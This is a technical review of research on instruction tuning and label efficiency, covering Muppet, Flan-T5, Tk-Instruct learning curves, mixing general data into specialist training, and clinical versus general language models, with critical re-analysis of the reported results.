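Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of RoBERTa-Base on increasing numbers of datasets, starting with 10, and fine-tuned each version on five of them. On four of the five, a small mixture gave worse results than no multi-task training. Scores overtook ordinary RoBERTa's between 10 and 25 datasets, usually after about 15, and then rose roughly in a straight line. The fifth, RTE, improved from the start, presumably because MNLI was in every mixture.

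This threshold applies to held-in tasks, since even the smallest mixture included all five test datasets. The team also added datasets in only one order, so the turning point may depend on which ones came early. Jang and colleagues later got good results from a single dataset when it resembled the test task, which fits the RTE result better than a general minimum of 15.

Muppet's most direct test of data efficiency was to fine-tune the same seven models on between 10% and 100% of two datasets left out of these mixtures. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Models that had trained on 34 or 40 datasets reached a given accuracy with much less data than ordinary RoBERTa, but Muppet presents these results as heatmaps and doesn't state how many labels were saved.

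The smallest subsets were also fairly large. CoLA has about 8,500 training examples and QNLI more than 100,000, so the 10% subsets had roughly 850 and 10,000 labels. QNLI was also not entirely new, because its creators built it from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that was in every mixture. CoLA is the more convincing case, especially because Ye and colleagues had found that multi-task training made BART worse at judging grammar.

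### Flan-T5 as a starting point

Longpre and colleagues ran a similar test with instructions, comparing three models on individual tasks: T5 fine-tuned on the task, Flan-T5 with no further training, and Flan-T5 fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuned Flan-T5 did at least as well as fine-tuned T5 on both held-in and held-out tasks. On five held-out tasks, Flan-T5 also improved much faster during fine-tuning and peaked at a higher accuracy than T5.

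Their speed comparison counts training steps, and both models have the same labels available. Faster convergence saves computation, but it doesn't show that Flan-T5 would do as well with fewer labels. Its higher peak performance does show a benefit with equal data.

Flan-T5 without further training sometimes beat T5 fine-tuned on the target task. Longpre and colleagues say this usually happened on tasks with little fine-tuning data. On a held-in task, Flan-T5 would have had an advantage because it had already trained on the same labels. On a held-out task, such a result means that instruction tuning on other tasks helped T5 more than fine-tuning on all the labels available for the target task.

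With plenty of labels, the order reverses, and models fine-tuned on the target task outperform those instruction-tuned on other tasks. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) tested models on spotting anomalies in business processes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama, instruction-tuned on other process tasks, scored 0.562. An 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on a large amount of data for this task scored 0.88, and even the far smaller RoBERTa scored 0.85.

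### Learning curves on 119 tasks

Gupta and colleagues drew the most detailed curves. They began with the 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the 119 English tasks held out from its training. They did this in two ways: with a separate model for each task, and with one joint model for all of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the ordinary T5 of the same size. These are the average ROUGE-L scores:

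| Labels per task | Labels in total | T5, separate | Tk-Instruct, separate | T5, joint | Tk-Instruct, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 11,500 | | 65.93 | | 66.78 |
| Up to 200 | 22,100 | 64.29* | 68.34 | 65.63* | 70.40 |
| Up to 1,000 | 94,900 | 68.91 | 71.71 | 68.10 | 73.14 |
| All | 374,700 | 70.99 | 72.04 | | 74.68 |

The asterisks mark a T5 model that was first trained on Tk-Instruct's 757 training tasks, but without instructions. Gupta and colleagues didn't test plain T5 with 200 labels.

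Their headline claim is that Tk-Instruct matches the state of the art with 6% of the data. The "state of the art" here is the team's own baseline, a set of separate T5 models trained on all the labels, which scored 70.99. Tk-Instruct, trained jointly on the tasks with 200 labels each, scored 70.40. Wang and colleagues had already scored 74.3 on these tasks with a larger fine-tuned T5.

The 6% also amounts to 22,100 labels, spread over tasks that often resemble one another, including 24 inference tasks and 18 that involve writing a title. Someone with 200 labels for a single task cannot train the joint model without finding labels for the other 118 tasks. The separate models are closer to that person's situation, and in that setting Tk-Instruct needed up to 1,000 labels per task, or 25% of the data, to pass T5's best score.

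### Different prompts for the two models

Even the separate models differed in their prompts as well as their starting point. Every Tk-Instruct prompt contained a task definition and two solved examples. The T5 baselines received only the input, so their training prompts were about a quarter as long.

T5 can learn a task from its labels when each task has a separate model, but the missing definition seriously handicaps it in joint training. Three of the 119 tasks give the model a statement and three sentences. The model must pick the sentence that follows from the statement in the first task, the one that contradicts it in the second, and the one that does neither in the third. Without a definition, nothing in the prompt distinguishes these tasks. Separate T5 models with up to 1,000 labels scored 95, 97 and 88 on them, while the joint T5 scored 41, 40 and 33, close to picking a sentence at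 random. The joint Tk-Instruct scored 74, 98 and 87.

That accounts for much of the gain on inference tasks, the largest gain Gupta and colleagues report. In joint training with up to 1,000 labels per task, Tk-Instruct led T5 by 84.2 to 67.2, but with separate models it led by only 80.3 to 77.8. The five-point overall advantage in joint training is therefore weak evidence of which model is the better starting point.

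The missing prompts also complicate Gupta and colleagues' estimate of how much instructions contribute. With 200 labels per task, Tk-Instruct scored four to five points higher than the T5 model trained on the same 757 tasks without instructions. They attribute this gap to the instructions in Tk-Instruct's earlier training, but the two models' prompts also differed during fine-tuning and testing.

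### Where Tk-Instruct's advantage came from

The 119 tasks have very different numbers of labels, from 17 to nearly 6,400. Sixteen have fewer than 200. On those tasks, raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 labels changes nothing, because all the labels are already in use. The scores for individual tasks in the appendix therefore allow a comparison on small datasets with exactly the same labels:

| Separate models, all labels for the task | Average on 16 tasks with 17 to 191 labels |
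|---|---|
| T5 | 46 |
| T5 after multi-task training without instructions | 54 |
| Tk-Instruct | 69 to 71 |

The range for Tk-Instruct comes from different runs on the same data.

These 16 tasks account for all of Tk-Instruct's lead among the separate models. On the other 103 tasks, Tk-Instruct and T5 both averaged about 72 with up to 1,000 labels. With all the labels, T5 rose to about 75, slightly ahead of Tk-Instruct with the same data and almost three points above Tk-Instruct with up to 1,000 labels. Tk-Instruct passed T5 overall with 25% of the data because it did so much better on the 16 small tasks, where both models used all the available labels. The result doesn't mean that it needed only a quarter of the labels on a typical task.

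The gain was more than 20 points with fewer than 200 labels, but it had disappeared with about a thousand. When labelled data are scarce, this finding is more useful than the headline result. The gain with few labels also agrees with earlier results, in which multi-task training added almost nine points to T5 with 20 to 70 labels.

Part of the 20-point gain probably came from the prompts, which included a definition and two solved examples. These matter most when there are few labels. Short training may also have contributed. Every model made only two passes through its data, so T5 processed 188 examples for a word-analogy task with 94 labels. It scored 2 out of 100, while Tk-Instruct scored 98 or more. T-Few processed 8,000 examples when learning from a few dozen labels. Instruction-tuned models converge faster, so stopping after two passes favours them, and T5 might have closed some of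 the gap with more passes.

### Tasks where T5 did better

Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms question rewriting and title writing, but the losses they report in joint training, 12 and 23 points against the best baseline, come from an error in a table. Most of the baseline scores from question rewriting onwards are one column too far to the right, so Tk-Instruct's title-writing score appears beside T5's inference score.

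The appendix lists the scores under the correct headings. On question rewriting, the best baseline scored 67.9 and Tk-Instruct scored 67.6. On title writing, they scored 45.2 and 44.0. Neither difference is large enough to support the claim.

Among the separate models, Tk-Instruct had two real losses to T5. With all the labels, it scored 44.6 to T5's 48.4 on title writing, and 74.4 to T5's 80.4 on deciding whether a text answers a question. It did better than T5 on coreference (82.8 to 74.4) and on turning data into text (59.1 to 52.8).

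### Base or instruct version

Someone fine-tuning a current open model usually has to choose between the base version and the tuned one, often labelled "instruct". The T5 results are weak evidence about which to choose, because today's base models may already have been trained on some instruction data, and instruct models now get far more training than Flan-T5 did.

In 2025, the developers of a large multimodal model for science fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of a small model, both directly and after further pretraining. The instruct version did better only on coding. They suggest that its original developer's training had added new coding skills, but in other subjects had mostly brought out abilities that the base version already had. Fine-tuning would bring out those abilities in either version. This explanation is a guess, and the result may not hold for someone with 200 labels,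 since the developers had a large fine-tuning set.

Munjal and colleagues found that the instruct version of Llama 3 3B solved 67.2% of the competition problems in Math-500 and the base version 29.0%, but above 70 billion parameters the base versions were competitive. Instruct models may therefore have a large head start only at small sizes. The study tested prompting, so it doesn't show how quickly either version learns from labels.

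*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. It counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Training base models on worked reasoning brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Training instruct models on small reasoning datasets changed few answers in either direction. The training sets differed and the instruct models had less left to gain, so these results don't show that base models learn faster.

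Fine-tuning an instruct model can even make it worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, trained several on 2,000 varied, high-quality examples and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. They also tried fine-tuning the base version and adding the resulting changes to the instruct version's parameters:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{instruct}} + (W_{\text{base, fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

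This is possible because the two versions have the same structure and very similar parameters. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Instruct version | Fine-tuned directly | With changes from the base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, direct fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three Qwen3 models and made little difference to most of the others. They think a model's existing ability to follow instructions interferes with learning new material.

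The benchmarks cover general abilities that the instruct models' developers had already worked hard to improve, so 2,000 more examples had little to add and could easily make the models worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company teaching a model its own document categories. However, scores also fell on benchmarks close to the training data. After direct fine-tuning on 2,000 coding examples, Qwen3 8B fell from 72.7 to 67.4 on coding, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50.9 to 41.5. Fine-tuning the base version instead and adding the resulting weight changes to the instruct model gave 73.5 and 51.7.

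None of these studies fine-tunes the base and instruct versions of a current model on the same few hundred labels for a new task and plots both curves. Tk-Instruct's advantage on small datasets may well persist in some form, but the 2025 and 2026 results give no reason to assume that an instruct version is always better. Trying both takes little effort compared with collecting more labels, but each needs a suitable learning rate and the same prompt format in training and use. Changing the prompt after fine-tuning lowered Qwen2-VL's performance on the galaxy task.

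More labels still help current models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four datasets from customers of Baseten, their employer. Tripling the number of new examples lowered the loss on held-out data in every experiment. The size of the improvement depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the size of the model, so users can't tell how many labels they need from a learning curve for someone else's dataset.

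Repeating the same examples was a poor substitute for new ones. After about two passes, the loss on held-out data began to rise, answer quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Long training on a narrow task can therefore undo part of the benefit of starting from an instruct model, which is one reason developers mix general instruction data into specialist training sets.

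## Adding general instruction data to a small specialist training set

Public general instruction datasets are free, so a developer with few labels for a target task can easily add them. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) describes a typical case, a 3-billion-parameter model for car repair trained on about 20,000 automotive examples and 52,000 general ones. When labels are scarce, the main question is whether the general data improve performance on the target task in addition to protecting the model's other skills.

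### General data first, then 2,000 to 10,000 specialist examples

Shi, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Specialist or Generalist?*, tested this on Meta's base model LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained it on general instructions, then on 2,000 to 10,000 examples of a target task, and compared the result with a model that had only the specialist training. They tried two general datasets. GPT4-Instruct has 52,000 machine-generated instructions with answers by GPT-4. LIMA has 1,000 examples, which its creators selected from questions and answers that people had written for online communities.

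One target was a broad mixture of 223 classification datasets from Super-Natural Instructions. The table gives accuracy on it, in percent.

| Model | Specialist examples | Specialist data only | GPT4-Instruct first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2,000 | 65.36 | 71.31 | 5.95 |
| 7B | 10,000 | 80.02 | 80.17 | 0.15 |
| 13B | 2,000 | 70.59 | 73.13 | 2.54 |
| 13B | 10,000 | 81.01 | 81.93 | 0.92 |

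With 5,000 test examples, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.15 points is indistinguishable from zero and the gain of 0.92 is doubtful. The gains with 2,000 specialist training examples are too large to attribute to sampling error. For the 7B model, adding 52,000 general examples raised the score about 40% as much as another 8,000 specialist examples would have.

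Most of the benefit came at the smallest training-set size. The 7B model gained an average of 2.00 points across all five sizes, which implies an average of about one point across the four sizes from 4,000 to 10,000.

Another experiment in the same paper conflicts with these figures. For the 7B model with 10,000 specialist examples, Shi and colleagues report 78.12% without general data, 82.48% with 10,000 general examples and 84.0% with 50,000. If those numbers are right, the gain is still almost six points at 10,000 specialist examples and doesn't shrink. They don't explain the discrepancy. The 13B results support the finding that the gain shrinks as specialist data increase, as do tests on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China. There, GPT4-Instruct helped a lot with 2,000 or 4,000 specialist examples and less when there were more of them.

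### Narrow tasks

The team also tried a broader target (all 756 English datasets in their version of Super-Natural Instructions) and two narrower ones (32 sentiment datasets and the Yelp review dataset alone). Adding GPT4-Instruct raised the ROUGE-L score on the broadest target by an average of 1.49 points for the 7B model and 0.58 for the 13B model. General data did not clearly help on sentiment or Yelp. With 2,000 specialist examples, adding LIMA lowered the sentiment scores by 0.25 and 0.56 points, which is too little to show real harm.

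Shi and colleagues conclude that general data help when the target is broad. But they drew equal numbers of examples from every dataset in a target, so the narrow targets also had far more labels per dataset:

| Target | Labels per dataset, 2,000 in total | Labels per dataset, 10,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 223 classification datasets | 9 | 45 |
| 32 sentiment datasets | 63 | 313 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 10,000 |

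Even the smallest sentiment training set had more labels per dataset than the largest classification set, where the 7B model's gain had disappeared. The results therefore fit a simpler explanation that general data help when each task has only a handful of labels. Yelp also left little room for improvement, since a model trained only on GPT4-Instruct already scored 91.68%.

The experiment doesn't cover narrow tasks with a few dozen labels. Testing one would help distinguish between the two explanations, and many people with scarce data are in this situation.

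### General training alone, unseen tasks and new wording

General instructions were a poor replacement for specialist labels. These are the 7B model's scores after each kind of training on its own:

| Target | 10,000 specialist examples only | GPT4-Instruct only | LIMA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 98.11 | 91.68 | 65.52 |
| Sentiment | 90.71 | 68.66 | 51.46 |
| Classification | 80.02 | 53.20 | 46.84 |
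| All English datasets (ROUGE-L) | 54.92 | 25.54 | 12.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.77 | 35.10 | 30.82 |
| Reasoning | 63.40 | 28.02 | 26.58 |
| Factual questions (F1) | 46.37 | 14.78 | 17.28 |

On classification, even 2,000 specialist examples gave 65.36%, 12 points more than the 52,000 general ones.

General data helped more on tasks left out of the specialist training than on tasks included in it. The team held out 29 classification datasets, on which models with only specialist training scored between 51% and 58%. Adding GPT4-Instruct raised accuracy by an average of 6.12 points, and adding LIMA raised it by 2.70. On the classification tasks in the specialist training set, GPT4-Instruct added an average of only 2.00 points. A developer who expects new kinds of request after release therefore has a stronger reason to include general data than one with a single fixed task.

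To test sensitivity to wording, the team had ChatGPT write 20 equivalent versions of the classification instructions. With 2,000 specialist examples, adding general data raised the average score across these versions by 6.64 points. The gain with the original wording was similar, at 5.95 points, so most of the improvement probably reflects better classification in general. The gap between the best and worst versions also narrowed, from 4.04 points to 2.42, which is better evidence that the model depended less on exact wording.

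### Factual questions and machine-written answers

GPT4-Instruct made the models worse at answering factual questions without a passage to consult, while LIMA made them better. Shi and colleagues blame false statements in GPT4-Instruct's machine-written answers. They tested this explanation on the 7B model with three other general instruction sets. One of them, LIMA-Chat, pairs LIMA's 1,000 questions with answers by ChatGPT.

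| General data | Who wrote the answers | Effect on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4-Instruct | GPT-4 | Worse |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | Worse |
| LIMA-Chat | ChatGPT | Worse |
| LIMA | People | Better |
| Dolly | People | No harm |

LIMA and LIMA-Chat differ only in their answers, so this is good evidence that the source of the answers matters. It is weaker evidence that errors caused the damage, because ChatGPT's answers presumably also differed from people's in length and style. If errors were the cause, they more likely increased the model's tendency to guess than taught it particular falsehoods, because a thousand answers to forum questions are unlikely to contain the wrong answers to many trivia questions. A direct test would be to correct the errors in LIMA-Chat without changing its style, then retrain the model.

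The harm to factual accuracy may be smaller today, because developers now mostly use data written by much stronger models than the ChatGPT of 2023. The harm also didn't extend to other skills. On a mixture of inference, commonsense and arithmetic questions, general data improved accuracy by an average of 0.65 points for the 7B model and 1.12 for the 13B model, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking as specialist data grew. This contrast between facts and reasoning would make sense if, as some researchers think, tuning mainly brings out abilities that a base model already has.

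### How far the results apply to FLAN

The general data in these experiments were open-ended, chatbot-style requests. FLAN's training data were academic datasets converted with templates, which Shi and colleagues used as *specialist* data. Their broad classification target was also a form of multi-task instruction tuning. They therefore measured what chatbot-style instructions add to training that resembles FLAN's, and we can infer little from this about what FLAN's data would add to a task with few labels. The Tk-Instruct learning curves are more relevant and had a similar shape, with a large advantage below 200 labels that disappeared by about 1,000.

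Brief, Ovadia and colleagues (2024), in *Mixing It Up*, used general data more directly linked to FLAN. Their set, Open-Orca, adds fuller answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the Flan 2022 collection. They fine-tuned four instruct models on 55 mixtures of seven financial datasets, Open-Orca and a set of mathematics problems. Models trained with either non-financial set differed clearly from the rest, and those trained with Open-Orca performed well across the financial tasks.

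Brief and colleagues suggest that general data act as a regulariser, keeping the model from moving too far from its starting point, but they didn't test this. Open-Orca contributed 30,376 examples, exactly as many as the seven financial datasets combined, so adding it to all seven doubled the amount of training, which may explain some of its benefit.

Their largest reported gains are also unreliable. Each gain is the difference between training on one dataset and training on the best of many mixtures, chosen by test score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about news headlines, three models all scored 67% when trained on it alone and 95% or 96% with the best mixture. The identical scores suggest that single-task training had failed, perhaps leaving each model to give the same answer every time. On classifying financial tweets by topic, the best mixture added only one to three points. *A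 Comparative Analysis of Instruction Fine-Tuning LLMs for Financial Text Classification* (2024) reports that single-task and multi-task training gave similar results on its financial datasets.

### The claim that 0.5% of the data is enough

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed*, argued for the opposite approach, training on only a small part of the target task's data. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Galactica, a base model trained on scientific text, and data from P3, the prompt collection used to train T0. They turned each example into a vector and chose a subset so that every natural language inference example was close to a chosen one. The table gives average accuracy on five natural language inference datasets.

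| Training data | Share of the P3 data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.19 |
| Four types of task, ten instructions per dataset | 100% | 54.06 |
| Four types of task, one instruction per dataset | 10% | 52.37 |
| All the inference data | 5% | 62.95 |
| Selected inference data | 0.5% | 56.64 |

The 0.5% was about 16,000 labelled inference examples, so labels weren't scarce in this experiment. Training on the selected data scored 2.6 points higher than training on the full mixture but 6.3 points lower than training on all the inference data, so more labels for the target task still helped a great deal. The experiment mainly shows that training on the other three types of task hurt performance on inference, as it did when Jang and colleagues compared single-task experts with T0 on closely related datasets.

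Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may apply only to inference. They also trained a small model on all the tasks together, whereas in the LLaMA experiments the specialist data came last. Training on the target task last gives a model a chance to recover from interference by other data.

### Amount, order and proportion

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on data size with quite different tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA on mathematics problems, coding exercises and ShareGPT, a set of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained on the sets separately or mixed together, using from 1/256 of each set to all of it.

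Dong and colleagues found that mixing generally helped with 1/256 of the data (about 340 ShareGPT conversations), although it hurt the 7B model's coding. With all the data, mixing usually hurt, and the 7B model's score fell from 49.1 to 47.5 in mathematics and from 18.4 to 14.6 in coding. The change from gain to loss came between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. The gains at small sizes remained after the researchers removed conversations about code and mathematics from ShareGPT, so hidden examples of the target tasks don't explain them. Extra training might, because each mixture contained more examples than the single set it was compared with.

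The order of training mattered more than the proportions. When the 7B model learned coding, then mathematics, then general conversations, it scored only 31.4 in mathematics. When it learned coding and mathematics together before the general data, it scored 32.6. Putting just 1/256 of the specialist data back into the final stage raised the second score to 41.9. It is therefore better to train on general data first, or mix it with the specialist data, than to finish on general data alone.

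Kotha and Liang (2026) varied the general share more systematically in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of target data. In some runs they mixed more web text into the fine-tuning, which they call replay. To match the loss reached with the best share of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for Flan, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code, according to their main results, although a figure caption gives 1.87 for mathematics. In this experiment the Flan data were the scarce target and the general data were raw text.

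In a web-navigation test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 32.86% accuracy after training on a limited set of human demonstrations. Mixing in general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. This is the best recent evidence that general instructions can improve performance on a specialist task, though it covers only one task and the 4.5% figure comes from the best of several mixtures.

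Kotha and Liang think replay works partly by reducing overfitting, in which a model learns the accidental features of a small training set. In a simple linear model, they showed that fine-tuning on a few noisy examples can be worse than guessing and that replay greatly reduces the error. Replay has a computing cost. If a fraction $\rho$ of the fine-tuning examples are general, training on the same target data takes

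$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

times as many steps, or four times as many when $\rho$ is 75%. It also helped less when the model had already met target data in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) explores that alternative, mixing the specialist data into pretraining, which few users can afford.

In Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a formula chooses the general share. If the training set has $M$ medical tokens and $G$ general ones, the formula treats it as equivalent to

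$$M + kG^{\alpha}$$

medical tokens, where small training runs supply estimates of $k$ and $\alpha$. For a budget of 10 million tokens and a test of biomedical questions, it recommended 67.7% general data. The resulting model scored 76.8%, compared with 76.4% for one trained on medical data alone. On the standard test set of 500 questions, that is a difference of two answers.

At the recommended mixture, the formula implies that one more general token helps as much as one more medical token. That is hard to believe, and two extra answers are little evidence for it. The more useful finding is that the model did equally well with a third of the medical data. But Li and colleagues report no model trained on that third alone, so the general data may have contributed nothing.

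*MoL for LLMs* (2025) recommends mixing medical and general text at a ratio of about one to one, but it aimed to balance medical and general ability. A developer who cares only about the target task has no reason to adopt that ratio without testing it.

### Specialist training on top of an instruct model

Many developers get their general instruction data indirectly, by starting from an instruct model. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how further specialist training affects such models. Earlier teams had built models for working with tables using different starting models and different data, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. Deng and colleagues trained three instruct models of about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, OLMo and Phi) on the data from four of these projects.

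The starting model affected scores much more than the amount of specialist data did. After training on the same data, OLMo scored 26.7 on questions about Wikipedia tables, Mistral 32.3 and Phi 37.7. Mistral averaged 53.5 across eight table tests with 13,000 training examples from one project and 54.7 with 66,000.

Specialist training often failed to carry over to similar datasets. One training set, which included TabFact, raised Mistral's accuracy at checking claims against tables from 62.3% to 86.8% on TabFact but lowered it from 42.8% to 27.7% on InfoTabs, which tests the same skill. Mistral without any table training was still the best version on five of the datasets outside the specialist training sets.

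Mistral also lost more than 20 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, such as using a required output format, while Phi improved slightly. Earlier general instruction tuning therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from such losses during specialist training. Deng and colleagues didn't mix general data into the specialist training, so we don't know whether that would have prevented Mistral's loss.

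A developer can also vary the instructions within the target task. *TCIA* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits an instruction into a basic request and a list of constraints, such as a word limit or a bullet-point format. It then adds, removes or swaps constraints, using ones from similar tasks in a public collection, and a language model writes the answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.7% on four tasks at their employer, Zoom, with no loss of general instruction-following ability. The method needs no new human labels, but it requires a model that can already answer the new instructions well.

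## Instruction-tuned general models against models trained on clinical text

A developer with few labels can add general instructions to a model's supervised training, or pretrain the model on raw text from the target domain. Medicine is the main test case for comparing the two approaches, because clinicians' labels are expensive and most records are private.

Clinical notes also differ from most published writing. Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, give examples such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture" and unexplained abbreviations. Even medical journal articles are a poor guide to this style because authors and editors have polished them.

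An instruction-tuned general model such as Flan-T5 is free to download, so a hospital pays only to adapt and run it. Clinical pretraining needs no labels, but it needs a large collection of notes. The developer can train a general model further on the notes (continued pretraining) or train a new model on them from scratch. Starting from scratch allows a vocabulary built from clinical text, which breaks fewer medical terms into fragments. Lehman and colleagues found that T5's general vocabulary splits the same notes into about 12% more tokens than a clinical one does.

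The main public source of clinical notes is MIMIC, a de-identified collection from a Boston hospital. Its two most recent versions together hold about 1.2 billion words, far less text than general models are trained on. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) introduced some of the first public models trained on MIMIC notes. These models beat general models on most of the tasks tested, but not on finding the names and other identifying details that a hospital must remove before sharing a note.

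### What pretraining on notes added

Lehman and colleagues compared 12 models on three tasks built from MIMIC notes:

- MedNLI, with about 11,000 training pairs, asks whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a patient's note.
- RadQA, with about 4,800 training questions, asks for the passage in a radiology report that answers a doctor's question.
- CLIP asks which sentences in a discharge summary contain follow-up information, such as an appointment or a change of medication. Each sentence can have up to seven labels.

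The team also trained its own T5 models from scratch on MIMIC. The larger one, Clinical-T5-Large, took about 220 hours and cost roughly $1,800.

In the table, RadQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. CLIP scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results with equal weight for every label.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | How the team used it | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
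|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220M | General | Fine-tuned | 81.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| T5-Large | 770M | General | Fine-tuned | 84.9 | 70.0 | 62.9 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770M | Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 87.2 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| T5-XL | 3B | General | Fine-tuned | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| RoBERTa | 345M | General | Fine-tuned | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| GatorTron | 345M | Mostly clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 88.3 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
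| BioClinRoBERTa | 345M | Articles and notes | Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11B | General | Prompted | 80.8 | 60.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | General | Prompted | 80.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 |

T5-Large and Clinical-T5-Large offer the cleanest comparison because they have the same structure and size. Training on clinical text raised scores by 2.3 to 4.5 points, enough to match a general T5 four times as large.

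Pretraining on more clinical notes didn't guarantee a better model. GatorTron's pretraining data included about 157 billion distinct tokens of clinical text, much of it private notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. BioClinRoBERTa was trained on less than one billion tokens of clinical text, plus a large body of research articles, and did at least as well. Their training methods also differed, so the extra notes may still have helped GatorTron, but a hospital evidently doesn't need an archive of that size to get a good model.

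A model that does better on medical exam questions is also not necessarily better at interpreting clinical notes. PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on research articles, scored ten points higher than GatorTron on questions from the US medical licensing exam but did worse on MedNLI and RadQA, which test comprehension of clinical text.

### Fine-tuned specialists and prompted generalists

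The last two rows of the table compare specialist models fine-tuned on thousands of labels with general models given one to three solved examples in the prompt. Both general models were instruction-tuned, including GPT-3, which was tested as text-davinci-003, a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They did much worse than the specialists, but this may reflect the difference in labelled data rather than a weakness of instruction tuning.

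T5-Base, a small model with no clinical pretraining, also beat Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-3 on all three tasks after fine-tuning. A large part of the specialist models' lead must therefore have come from fine-tuning.

Lehman and colleagues cut the training sets to 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% to test the effect of having fewer labels. On MedNLI, GatorTron and BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3 even at 1% (about 110 pairs). On RadQA, the prompted models did better at 1% (49 questions), but GatorTron had overtaken them at 5% (about 240 questions). On CLIP, every fine-tuned model beat the prompted models with just five discharge summaries, although these contain hundreds of labelled sentences.

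Prompting was difficult on CLIP partly because of the dataset's labelling conventions. CLIP treats a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" as a separate sentence, and gives it the same label as the next sentence if that one is important. It also has a category called "Other Appointment Related Instructions", whose name doesn't make clear what belongs in it. A model can learn these conventions from training examples, but can't infer them from a general ability to follow instructions. RadQA resembles the question-answering tasks in Flan-T5's training, which may be why prompting did better there.

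Both methods used more labels than the number reported. The team chose prompts using 200 labelled validation examples, and learning rates for many of the fine-tuned models using larger validation sets. Flan-T5-XXL's validation accuracy on MedNLI fell from 83.5% to 62% when the prompt listed the three possible answers in a different order and ended with "Answer:". A hospital with no labels could easily pick the worse prompt without knowing it.

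The missing test was to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on the same labels, and Lehman and colleagues list this among their limitations.

### Fine-tuning Flan-T5 on the same tasks

Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* They fine-tuned Flan-T5, ordinary T5 and two clinical T5 models, all with about 770 million parameters. One clinical model was trained from scratch on MIMIC. The other started from SciFive, a T5 model further pretrained on biomedical articles, and was then pretrained on MIMIC. The team repeated the fine-tuning on five different splits of the data. The table gives average F1 scores on two of the clinical tasks and on three tasks that use journal articles.

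| Task | Ordinary T5 (better of two versions) | Flan-T5 | T5 trained on MIMIC | SciFive, then MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadQA | 68.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| CLIP (macro F1) | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| HOC (classifying cancer abstracts) | 84.9 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
| BC5CDR (chemical and disease names) | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| NCBI (disease names) | 85.1 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

The MIMIC model scored about two or three points higher than Flan-T5 on clinical notes, but Flan-T5 scored between two and five points higher on journal articles. The model trained on both kinds of text did slightly better than Flan-T5 on the articles and slightly worse on the notes.

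Li and colleagues describe Flan-T5 as comparable to the MIMIC model on clinical tasks because the difference was statistically significant on only one measure, the RadQA F1 score. This description slightly favours Flan-T5, since a test based on five splits can miss real differences of this size, and the two models' 95% confidence intervals on CLIP macro F1 don't overlap. Clinical pretraining seems more likely to give a small advantage than none, though the comparison of fine-tuned specialist models with prompted Flan-T5 suggested a much larger one.

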